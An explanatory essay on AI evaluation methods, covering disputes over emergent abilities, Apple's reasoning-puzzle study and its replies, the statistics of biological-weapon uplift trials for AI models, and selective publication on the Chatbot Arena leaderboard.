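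Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score all started to improve noticeably only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. Scoring multiple-choice answers as right or wrong can't explain why the other two measures also stayed flat before that point. However, this result is about when improvement begins, and the improvement itself may be gradual.

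*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Its models were small, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. Real jumps could plausibly occur when a task needs several separate skills, because a model that has learned all but one may fail until it learns the last. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a version of this idea and find it interesting.

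*Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The original examples are now mainly of historical interest, because leading models long ago mastered three-digit addition and do very well on MMLU.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a sudden change in the other direction. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They worried that models had seen the answers to standard mathematics tests during training, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

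- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
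- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked each list of moves. The list didn't have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Ordinary language models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored near zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had most of their token allowance left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The Guardian and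 The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and critics of AI took it as proof that the models don't reason.

### A reply that its author called a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. It listed as authors "C. Opus" of Anthropic and Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. C. Opus was Claude Opus, an AI model. *Anthropic fires back* (Blackman, 2025) first attributed the paper to Anthropic and was later corrected. A revised version of the paper no longer lists Claude as an author because the site that hosts it doesn't allow AI authors, but Lawsen still credits Claude with most of the writing.

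The Decoder reported that Lawsen then described the reply as a joke full of errors. In his account, quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he had meant it as "obvious satire" and realised his mistake when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see serious submissions of about the same quality.

Some of the joke's arguments were correct, but it had gone viral as a refutation, so readers had to work out which ones were sound.

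### Long answers and small slips

The reply's first objection was that models reached their output limit on Tower of Hanoi. The revised version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. The table shows how long the answers get, and how often a model would finish without an error if it averaged one mistake every 150 moves.

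| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

A full answer for 13 disks exceeds the models' output limit, so it was an error to count failures on towers that size or larger as failures of reasoning. Apple's revised paper omits every tower above 12 disks. But the models' accuracy collapsed at about seven to nine disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the limit.

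The first version of the reply seemed to explain this by assuming that a model restates its whole list of moves at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. He now argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that abbreviated its answer "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but a model that merely stops early would leave a correct but unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves.

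Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations more cleanly in a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

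Accumulated slips could explain much more. The apparent collapse has the same cause as the jump in exact-match scores, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves that all have to be right. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. One slip every 150 moves on average would produce almost exactly that pattern, without any sudden loss of ability. It would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, because a model can know the method and still slip in carrying it out. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove the problem, as all 255 moves in an eight-disk puzzle still have to be correct.

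Shojaee and colleagues considered a similar explanation and rejected it because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when they set its temperature to zero. But the model can still make mistakes at that setting, which only removes the randomness in its answers. Their better evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th move with 12, so the slip rate isn't constant. A constant slip rate also doesn't explain why models tend to write less on harder puzzles.

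The Hanoi result shows that these models couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of exact steps without help, which is a real weakness but a much narrower one than an inability to reason. This would have been clearer if the paper had reported the average number of correct moves before the first error alongside the solve rate.

### Crossings with no solution

The reply was right about River Crossing. Apple used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles. With that boat, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs of actors and agents, but not for six or more. Apple had scored models as failing these unsolvable puzzles.

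This was an error rather than a defensible choice of measure. A researcher could reasonably include impossible puzzles to test whether models notice that they can't be solved, but would then have to give models credit for saying so.

The revised paper drops the puzzles with six or more pairs. It explains that they need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This understates the problem, because these puzzles have no solution with a smaller boat. Shojaee and colleagues add that their finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

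Accumulated slips can't easily explain failure on such a short puzzle. But not all reasoning models had this weakness. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had little trouble with the small crossings. It also solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, though the larger boat makes the puzzle much easier. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where solutions exist but are scarce. The number of pairs was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, as the reply had argued solution length is in general.

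Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World instructions asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions might have put effort into work that didn't raise its score.

### A program instead of a list of moves

Lawsen's last objection was to Apple's choice of task. He asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give reliable figures. The result is believable, but it shows whether a model can write down the method, while Apple tested whether it could carry out the steps itself. Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data.

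They defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands integration. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with tools for running code. Both positions are reasonable, because testing without tools is better for studying how a model works and testing with tools is better for predicting what people can do with it.

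Most of the work people now care about falls on Chan's side of that line. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had tools, was published within a year of Apple's paper. That estimate makes the puzzles a poor basis for predicting that AI would soon stop improving at useful work, though it doesn't show that newer models can list a thousand Hanoi moves without a mistake.

Apple has slightly softened the wording of its paper *Illusion of Thinking*. Its web page for the paper refers to "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but the revised abstract omits "crucial" and "true". *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a response to the paper, places it in a long line of claims about what language models can't do, and notes that larger models have since overcome many of the problems earlier critics identified, such as GPT-3's failure on Word in Context.

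## Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology: two trials

Puzzles and exams test a model on its own. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers run uplift trials, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do.

These trials are usually small because they are expensive and each one exposes more people to dangerous information. Small trials often give unclear results. The usual statistical rules for such results are meant to stop researchers from announcing effects that aren't real, but in a safety test, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake.

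### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study of 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the biologists' version didn't refuse dangerous questions.

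All participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. The footnote doesn't specify a group, but it probably refers to the experts, whose gain was larger.

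### One test or fifty

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. If GPT-4 made no difference, each test would still have a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. OpenAI doesn't state how many tests it corrected for. Correcting only across the ten accuracy tests would have given a threshold of 0.005.

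The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised scores by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test would detect it about 79% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only about 24% of the time at 0.001.

Marcus argued that OpenAI shouldn't have used the correction, which is meant for studies where a researcher tries many hypotheses and reports the one that happened to work. He said OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test of total accuracy. He called this the opposite of p-hacking, because an unnecessary correction had made a result that should have counted as significant look non-significant. He thought this was probably inadvertent. He also stressed that a non-significant result from such small groups doesn't show there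 is no effect, and that a single malicious expert who succeeds could cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI had already conceded much of this in the same publication, where it acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects and that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when the purpose is to warn of danger.

There is still a case for the correction, because a worried analyst could have picked other outcomes instead of total accuracy, such as completeness or the number of people who scored above some cutoff. OpenAI doesn't say that it chose total accuracy as its main outcome before seeing the data, and a test picked afterwards has the forking-paths problem that Gelman and Loken described. Marcus himself wanted a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test.

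Some of his other evidence shows why people correct for multiple comparisons. He pointed out that on one of the five tasks, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested that GPT-4 might make experts four times as likely to succeed. But if GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach that score, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time.

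Marcus also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to a run of coin tosses with a 1 in 32 chance. This comparison overstates the evidence, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

False alarms are also a problem. A developer can learn almost nothing from a warning system that goes off for 92% of harmless models, and staff would soon ignore it.

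The correction helps show which of the 50 comparisons reflect a real effect, while Marcus's test addresses whether GPT-4 made people more accurate overall. Most readers wanted to know the latter, so Marcus was right that his test should have been the main result, although his evidence was weaker than he suggested.

An upper limit on the effect would have been more useful than either verdict. If the footnote refers to the experts, we can estimate one. A one-sided p-value below 0.05 means that the gain of 0.88 points was at least 1.68 standard errors above zero, so the standard error was at most 0.52. The 95% upper limit on the true gain is then at most 0.88 + 1.68 × 0.52, or about 1.8 points. "At most a mild uplift" is a fair summary only if 1.8 points is mild, and OpenAI admits that nobody knows how large an increase would be dangerous. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,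 thought the company's wording might overstate its results.

### Nine successes among 153 people

Written answers can't show whether someone could do the practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do that work, in the largest trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that used harmless materials to model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

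The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23. The trial found no significant difference, but it couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

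Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and a trial with few successes provides little information about the difference between groups.

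They later used the internet group's actual success rate, 6.6%, to calculate how likely the trial was to detect an effect of AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12.3%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the chance would have been 73%. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would have required roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

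The team replaced its preregistered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It also lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original value, because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. It made both changes before anyone doing the analysis knew who had used AI, so it couldn't have chosen them to favour one group.

Unlike OpenAI, Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across the separate tasks, reasoning that each one tests a distinct skill. This made no difference among all 153 participants, because no task showed a significant effect even without a correction. But among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of AI users and 62.5% of the others succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for the four separate task outcomes would have set the threshold at 0.0125,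 and the result would have missed it.

### A second analysis of the same data

Because so few people finished, the team fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. Such a model combines the data with prior assumptions and gives a probability for each possible size of effect. This one allowed for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the tasks. It also treated the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so if AI users did better on one task, the estimated effect on the others rose as well.

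| Analysis | When the team chose it | Success rate with AI ÷ rate without | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Before the trial | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, Bayesian | After seeing the results | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, Bayesian | After seeing the results | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | Before seeing the results | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
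| Growing cells, regular attenders | Before seeing the results | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |

The estimate for the core tasks rose from 0.79 to 1.32 because the planned analysis used only the nine people who finished, while the Bayesian model also used the tasks on which AI users did better. The figure of 1.42 is instead the predicted effect on a new, similar task. Multiplying it by itself for each step of a longer project would be wrong, because the model's estimate for the three core tasks together is lower.

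"No significant difference" and "possibly a moderate uplift" are therefore compatible. The planned analysis and the model's estimate for a typical task have the same upper limit, 2.62. The extra data mainly made it less likely that AI worsened performance. Hong and colleagues write that AI did not "substantially increase" completion, but that claim is too strong if a doubling counts as substantial.

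Under the model, the probability that AI helps with a typical task is 85.5%. That is too low for someone who needs to be 95% sure of an effect before announcing it, but the probability of no effect is also far short of the 95% that someone might require before removing a safeguard.

The team discloses that it chose the pooled analysis after the fact. Low completion rates were a good reason to do so, and that reason didn't depend on which group did better. The team also selected the model by how well it predicted held-out data, and its other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But if AI users had clearly done better on the core tasks, the team might not have looked for a more sensitive analysis. The 1.42 estimate is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a new trial, which could make average success across tasks its main outcome.

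In further exploratory results, AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps form sequences and people who get an early lead tend to stay ahead at later steps.

How much AI helps novices seems to depend heavily on the type of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts this trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

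### A classification close to the line

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). That level applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. One piece of evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring one. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

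People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, it had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at five times. The result was below the limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. Other tests had also raised concern, and the company applied the safeguards.

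The ratio is very sensitive to the internet group's score. At 12%, the lower end of that group's range, the uplift would have been 5.3 times, which is above both limits. At 38%, the upper end, it would have been 1.7 times, which is below both. With the internet group at 25%, the upper limit could not have been reached, since even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much.

A different outcome measure could also have changed the result. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so if Anthropic had counted only plans without such failures, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift.

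The comparison group matters just as much. In the same trial, people using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. People using Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, but only 1.5 times as high as those using Sonnet 4. If a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, three successive gains of 1.5 times would each look modest but compound to 3.4 times. Anthropic's stated baseline for ASL-3 avoids this problem because it is fixed at what people could achieve with the tools of 2023.

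The classification depended mainly on the burden of proof. Anthropic required evidence that the model was safe enough, so a result near the limit led to more safeguards. If it had required proof that the uplift exceeded 2.8 times, the same trial would have led to fewer. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether tests like these support such decisions. Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that written trials are imperfect proxies for real attacks and that a laboratory pilot with eight people had shown no uplift.

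The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

A later framework from Amazon puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is dangerous. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, count uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Their study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Under this rule, a small study is more likely than a large one to clear a dangerous model.

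To measure how much AI improves an existing plan, they had people write a plan without AI on the first day and revise it with AI on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day.

### The newest models

Anthropic relies less on trials with novices in its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it listed a virology uplift trial for the next safety level, ASL-4, but no repeat of the novice trial.

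Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 card that also covers Claude Mythos 5, treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. A trial with novices would probably not change that classification, since Anthropic already assumes the capability exists. Whether the model could help make novel weapons was harder to decide. Anthropic judged that it didn't cross that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up experts' work.

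Other cards compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. These comparisons are a reasonable argument for keeping the older model's safeguards, but they don't measure how much either model would help someone who otherwise had only the internet.

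The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, has the same limitation. Reflection gave a small number of novices five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The results included a significant outlier, and Reflection concluded only that neither model offers novices material uplift. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift over the internet. If the outlier was an unusually good plan, it also deserves more attention than it would in most experiments, because one unusually successful novice is the kind of risk such a trial is meant to detect.

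Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

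## Chatbot Arena rankings and selective publication

A sound test can still mislead if a company runs it many times and publishes only the best result. Critics accused AI companies of doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two AI models and votes for the better one. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By April 2025, it had collected about three million votes. Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that the site's scores were influencing how people judged billions of dollars of investment.

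### From votes to ratings

A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one or declares a tie. Arena could rank models by the share of contests they win, but that would reward a model for facing weak opponents. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

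Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without testing every pair, but the method needs a chain of common opponents linking the models and assumes that their relative strengths stay the same.

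For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points after n votes. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### Private tests before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see how each scored, and publish only the result they liked. Arena leaves these private contests out of the data it releases, so the team had to collect its own data. From January to March 2025, the team's program joined 5,864 contests, about 150 a day, and asked both models in each who had made them. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the ratings.

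The team counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared only on a separate leaderboard for tasks with images. These counts are estimates because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Two of the 27 gave only one answer each that named Meta, and some of Arena's own test models gave answers that named OpenAI or Google. The counts could also be too low, because the team found 14 more private models that it couldn't attribute to anyone.

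Meta's use of private testing was exceptional, even if the count is slightly off. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models in total, or roughly three tests for every four public models.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. Its latest model, Command A, ranked 19th when The Logic covered the dispute. The authors disclose this interest and explain that Cohere learned about the private testing after asking Arena in November 2024 why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely.

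### How much the best of 27 owes to luck

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of 27 normally distributed errors is on average about two standard errors above zero, so the highest-rated variant will score about 20 points above its true rating. The usual 95% confidence interval also extends about 20 points in each direction, so for that variant it would miss the true rating about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

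If the variants differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score also tends to select a better model. The table splits the winner's apparent lead over the average variant into a part due to quality and a part due to luck, assuming the variants' true ratings are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
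| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the variants differ more, the apparent lead is larger, but a smaller part of it is due to luck. Much of the argument between the platform and Singh and colleagues came from not separating luck from real differences between the variants.

The paper's original simulation suggested that private testing could add about 100 points to a score. In its published reply, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. The revised paper simulates individual contests and finds a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, though a summary box still gives 100 points for ten. A 50-point gain implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, only about three of the 50 points would come from luck.

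Arena estimated that luck adds about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. An appendix to the paper calculates 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but it uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The exact calculation gives about 14, so the two sides nearly agree on the effect of luck. The Decoder reported the researchers' response that identical variants are unrealistic. That is true, but when variants differ, less of the gain comes from luck.

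*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the platform, argues that helping a developer find its best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. That argument is fair if readers only want to know how well the published model does with Arena's voters, but less fair if they use the rankings to compare companies. A company whose models are worse on average can finish ahead of a rival by testing 27 variants while the rival tests one, and readers may wrongly conclude that the first company builds better models.

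Arena and Meta could settle how much of Meta's result came from luck by publishing the ratings of all 27 variants and the number of votes for each.

### The same model, entered twice

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

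Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the first version of the paper had left them out. The revised paper includes the intervals, which extend roughly 20 points either side of each score. If they are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time. So Arena is right that nothing unusual happened. But the noise was enough to move a model past four competitors, and a company allowed to choose between the two scores would have published the higher one.

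In a second test, two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models scored between them. Equally good variants would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, assuming the team didn't pick this pair for its large gap. Here, private testing probably found a variant that voters really preferred.

### Unequal shares of the data

Every contest also gives developers information about what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues used public records of how many contests each model had appeared in to estimate that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Their combined share is slightly more than the 38.6% that went to 124 open models combined, whose weights anyone can download.

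LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. The lower figure covers only models with fully open-source licences, so it leaves out models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download but under a more restrictive licence. Adding them gives the paper's figure of 38.6%, close to LMArena's. The two figures may still measure different things, since LMArena elsewhere reports that over 40% of contests include an open model. Each contest has two models, so open models could appear in 40% of contests while filling as few as 20% of the places. Both sides can settle this point from the public records once they agree on what to count.

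The paper's comparison of how often Arena showed each company's models is weaker. It reports the highest daily rate for any model from each company, which was 34% for OpenAI and Google and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. These rates come from small samples, with 34 appearances in 100 scraped contests on one day for OpenAI and five in 151 for Reka. Using the highest rate also inflates the figures for companies with many models, just as picking the best of 27 scores inflates a result. Chance alone can't explain the gap, but Arena doesn't deny it and says it shows the leading models more often to give users a better experience.

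To test whether Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. An AI model then judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, did not improve, which suggests that the models had learned to answer Arena-style questions without becoming more capable in general.

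Arena pointed out that no humans voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues note that Arena-Hard rankings correlate very closely with the human ones, but a correlation across ordinary models doesn't show that people would favor a model trained on Arena data as strongly as the AI judge did. If they did, the gain would be about 200 points, ten times the gain from luck in the 27-variant example. A large company already trains on plenty of other conversations, so it would probably gain less. Public data isn't enough to settle the question, but a blind test on Arena could.

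### Retired models

In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues tracked appeared in an average of ten contests or fewer, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. About 20% of proprietary models were still active, compared with about 12% of open ones. Arena's policy was to retire models when several others were cheaper and better. Open models may have met that condition more often, so the difference doesn't establish favouritism.

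Retiring models can distort the ratings if users' questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was retired before this change could not benefit from it.

Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem with four simulated models and two kinds of task. One model beat one rival only 10% of the time on the first kind but 80% on the second. When this model was removed before the second kind became common, the ranking of all four changed. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but its win rates are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how far off Arena's real rankings were.

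### Who knew about the option

Arena denied having an unstated policy or favoring certain companies. It said it had published its rules on 1 March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

The rules Willison (2024) quoted that April allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, but the quoted passage doesn't mention entering several variants at once. In its reply to the paper, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that this was allowed, which comes close to admitting that the existing one didn't. Cohere's nine tests are also weak evidence of equal access, because some of them were part of the team's own experiment and took place after Cohere had learned about the option.

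Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew what was possible. But academics may have had fewer models to test. Arena's messages to developers would show whom it told, but they aren't public. The public evidence indicates that Arena had disclosed private testing in general, but had not disclosed that one developer might be choosing from dozens of variants.

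### The Llama 4 model that users couldn't get

Meta's handling of Llama 4 is easier to judge. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that Meta, which had 27 private variants, finished second. The model it entered, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the version it released for download.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, the platform said Meta had customised this model to appeal to human voters and "should have made it clearer" that it had done so. The platform published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

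The word "Experimental" was a partial disclosure, but few readers would have guessed from it that they couldn't use the second-place model. More votes would have made the experimental model's rating more precise but would not have shown how good the released model was, so luck wasn't the main problem. Whatever Meta intended, presenting a score for one model as evidence about another fails the first test for telling choice from distortion, which is whether both address the same question.

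### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has since fixed this problem in its written policy. The version updated in April (Arena, 2026) allows an early ranking only if the developer confirms in writing that it will release the identical model. The developer must release the model within two weeks of its score, and Arena removes the model if the developer misses the deadline or releases a different version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was recording changes to its rating method in a public log.

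Arena didn't adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish every private result. Developers can still test multiple variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had also proposed a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but Arena sets no fixed limit. With a standard error of 10 points, a limit of three would cut the most that luck could add from 20 points to about 8.5.

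Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. Those new votes don't share the chance errors that got the variant chosen. Under the rule Arena proposed in 2025, a model with 2,000 earlier votes would need 2,000 new ones. If the model were the top scorer among 27 equally good variants, luck would inflate its initial score by about 16 points, or about eight once Arena pooled the old and new votes. Using only the new votes would remove this inflation but widen the confidence interval. The 2026 policy no longer specifies how many new votes are needed. Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes, when luck could add 22 points.

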